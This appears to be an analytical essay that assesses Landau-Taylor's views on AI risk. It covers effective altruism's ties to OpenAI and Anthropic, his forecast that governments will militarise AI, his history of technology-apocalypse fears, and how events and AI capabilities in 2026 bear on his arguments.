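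In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI a grant of $10 million a year for three years, and Holden Karnofsky, who ran the foundation, joined OpenAI's board. The foundation disclosed in its announcement that Karnofsky was engaged to Daniela Amodei and shared a house with her brother Dario, an OpenAI researcher. In 2021 the Amodeis left OpenAI to found Anthropic, citing ideas about alignment, and Bankman-Fried's company FTX soon invested $500 million in it.

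From 2015 to 2022 the movement also invited AI companies to recruit at its EA Global conferences.

He is less precise about who controls what. He writes that the household of Karnofsky and Daniela Amodei has overseen billions of dollars in donations and separately controls Anthropic. He leaves out Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, the couple whose Facebook fortune supplied most of Open Philanthropy's money. Daniela Amodei is also only one of Anthropic's seven co-founders.

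A larger gap in the argument is that helping these companies may not have sped up AI by much. A company of Google's size had its own commercial reasons to develop AI. Google bought DeepMind in 2014, and its researchers published the transformer, the design behind ChatGPT and its rivals, in 2017. Still, the Effective Altruism Forum reader agreed that the movement had achieved the opposite of its goals. A LessWrong reader partly defended Yudkowsky by pointing to his 2017 dialogue about a careless drone company. The reader took it as a warning that effective altruists could not make OpenAI safe by working there.

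### What a persuaded government would do

Landau-Taylor expects the same mistake to have the same result in Washington. If the campaigners convince the American government that AI is too powerful to leave to private companies, he writes, "it will drive research and development for military purposes". He says the government has done this with every powerful new technology of the past hundred years, and he expects Berkeley rationalists to take jobs in the military laboratories.

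One of his own examples weakens his argument. He compares the AI campaigners to the environmentalists whose opposition to nuclear power led to the building of coal plants. But those environmentalists did help to hold back a powerful technology, while governments kept their nuclear weapons. The precedent suggests that a government may restrict the civilian use of a technology while pursuing its military use, which people who fear extinction would find no more comforting than his version.

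In the LessWrong discussion, one commenter thought soldiers might be safer custodians than Silicon Valley, because they are used to thinking about adversaries and have no culture of moving fast and breaking things. Another put spending on AI safety at about $0.1 billion and spending on AI capabilities at about $200 billion. On those figures, an extra $10 billion for each would multiply safety spending a hundredfold and raise capabilities spending by 5 per cent. The arithmetic is sound, but the argument works only if a frightened government would pay for safety at all, which Landau-Taylor doubts.

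Events in 2026 did not fit his forecast or the campaigners' hopes very well. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) describes a June 2026 executive order for a "voluntary framework" under which the government can examine leading models up to 30 days before release. According to Lawfare, the Commerce Department used export controls on 12 June to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July, and OpenAI limited the first release of one of its own models at the government's request. Lawfare calls the result a licensing system in practice, though the order disclaims any licensing requirement.

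So the government did restrict private companies, which the 2025 essay had not predicted. But the measures that Lawfare describes applied to finished models, and Anthropic's two were available again in under three weeks. The government also pays for military uses of AI. In July 2025 the Defense Department announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. But private companies develop that AI mostly with private money, which is far from the state taking charge of the research. His forecast may still come true, since he gave no date for it.

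### Better institutions as the alternative

Landau-Taylor advises people who fear AI to improve institutions in general. He wants officials who understand the fields they regulate, universities free of fraud, and technology companies run by engineers who know their own production process. In his view, these improvements would help society handle AGI if it comes soon and would be worth the effort even if it never does.

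This advice is sensible for someone who has decades to act. It looks much weaker on a short schedule, because by his own theory long periods of decay separate the bursts of rebuilding. He criticises Yudkowsky for waiting on a breakthrough that nobody knows how to produce, and the same criticism applies to waiting on a general revival of American institutions.

### The lifecycle of an apocalypse

In *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse*, published in Palladium in April 2026, Landau-Taylor examines why so many people have expected technology to destroy civilisation when it has not yet done so. He finds no popular fear of this kind before the First World War, even in the decades when trains and electric light were changing city life. Victorian intellectuals worried that coal would run out, but the public hardly noticed.

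After 1918 the fear was widespread. Stanley Baldwin, a former British prime minister, warned that the next war would wipe out European civilisation, mainly from the air. The Second World War killed about 7 per cent of Europeans, which Landau-Taylor says is roughly the toll of the Thirty Years' War, fought with pikes and muskets. Later generations feared radioactive fallout, overpopulation, running out of resources, nuclear winter and global warming.

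He describes a pattern that begins when intellectuals identify something that would end civilisation if it went far enough. Their reasoning is usually sound within its assumptions. Some of them then argue in public that it could happen within a decade or two, using looser assumptions, as the careful ones admit. Activists, journalists and novelists spread the story and drop the caveats. After twenty or thirty years without a catastrophe, most people lose interest, often though no one has refuted the original argument. If popular fear of AI dates from the release of ChatGPT in 2022, it should fade in the 2040s.

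For the careful stage of the AI story, he cites Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast of transformative AI. To simplify the analysis, she based it on a path she called "relatively unrealistic". He also cites *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario from 2025, which had to add a note explaining that 2027 was its authors' most likely year and that their median dates ran from 2028 to 2032.

The history is weak evidence about whether AI is dangerous, because every completed case on such a list has to be a false alarm. Nobody would be left to write about a true one. People also averted some of the predicted disasters by acting on the warnings, which makes those cases successes for the kind of campaign he is criticising. Landau-Taylor credits industry with cleaning up pollution, yet he also says that most wealthy countries mandated the improvements in the 1970s. Under an international treaty, manufacturers replaced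 the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer.

He is just as dismissive of attempts to pool expert opinion. Katja Grace has surveyed AI researchers about when they expect superhuman AI, and he says there is no reason to think we can learn anything about the event from such a pile of predictions. He cites Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, who study forecasting, for the view that predictions of this sort are uninformative. He has a point, because forecasters improve by seeing how their predictions turn out, and nobody has had that practice with superintelligence. But he goes too far, since a survey can at least show whether the people building a technology expect it soon and how much they disagree.

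Landau-Taylor writes in Palladium that each prediction deserves to be judged on its technical merits, and he does not claim that past false alarms refute the new one. He accepts that technology's power to destroy grows over time, so that we are surely closer to catastrophe than people were in 1918. He asks only that readers demand the whole argument, including the step from "possible" to "soon". As of that April, AI did not seem to him especially close to destroying civilisation.

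### His doubts against the AI of late 2026

That step looks much less like guesswork now than it did in January 2025. AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. These results are a better basis for a short-term forecast than intuition, although nobody knows what level of performance would count as AGI.

Some forecasters put numbers on the step. *My AI Opinions*, a post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, gives a 25 per cent chance that AI will be able to do 90 per cent of knowledge-work jobs by 2027. It gives even odds that AI clearly smarter than the top human geniuses in most fields would follow within four years. Landau-Taylor could object that these numbers are still intuitions.

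His narrow claim that nobody can name the year AGI will arrive is still defensible, but his broader claim that there is no reason to think it is coming soon is much harder to defend. Giving up the broader claim would not lead him to support a pause, however. He wrote in 2025 that if he were convinced AGI would arrive during the present period of decline, he would want it to come sooner, before the institutions that have to deal with it get any worse.
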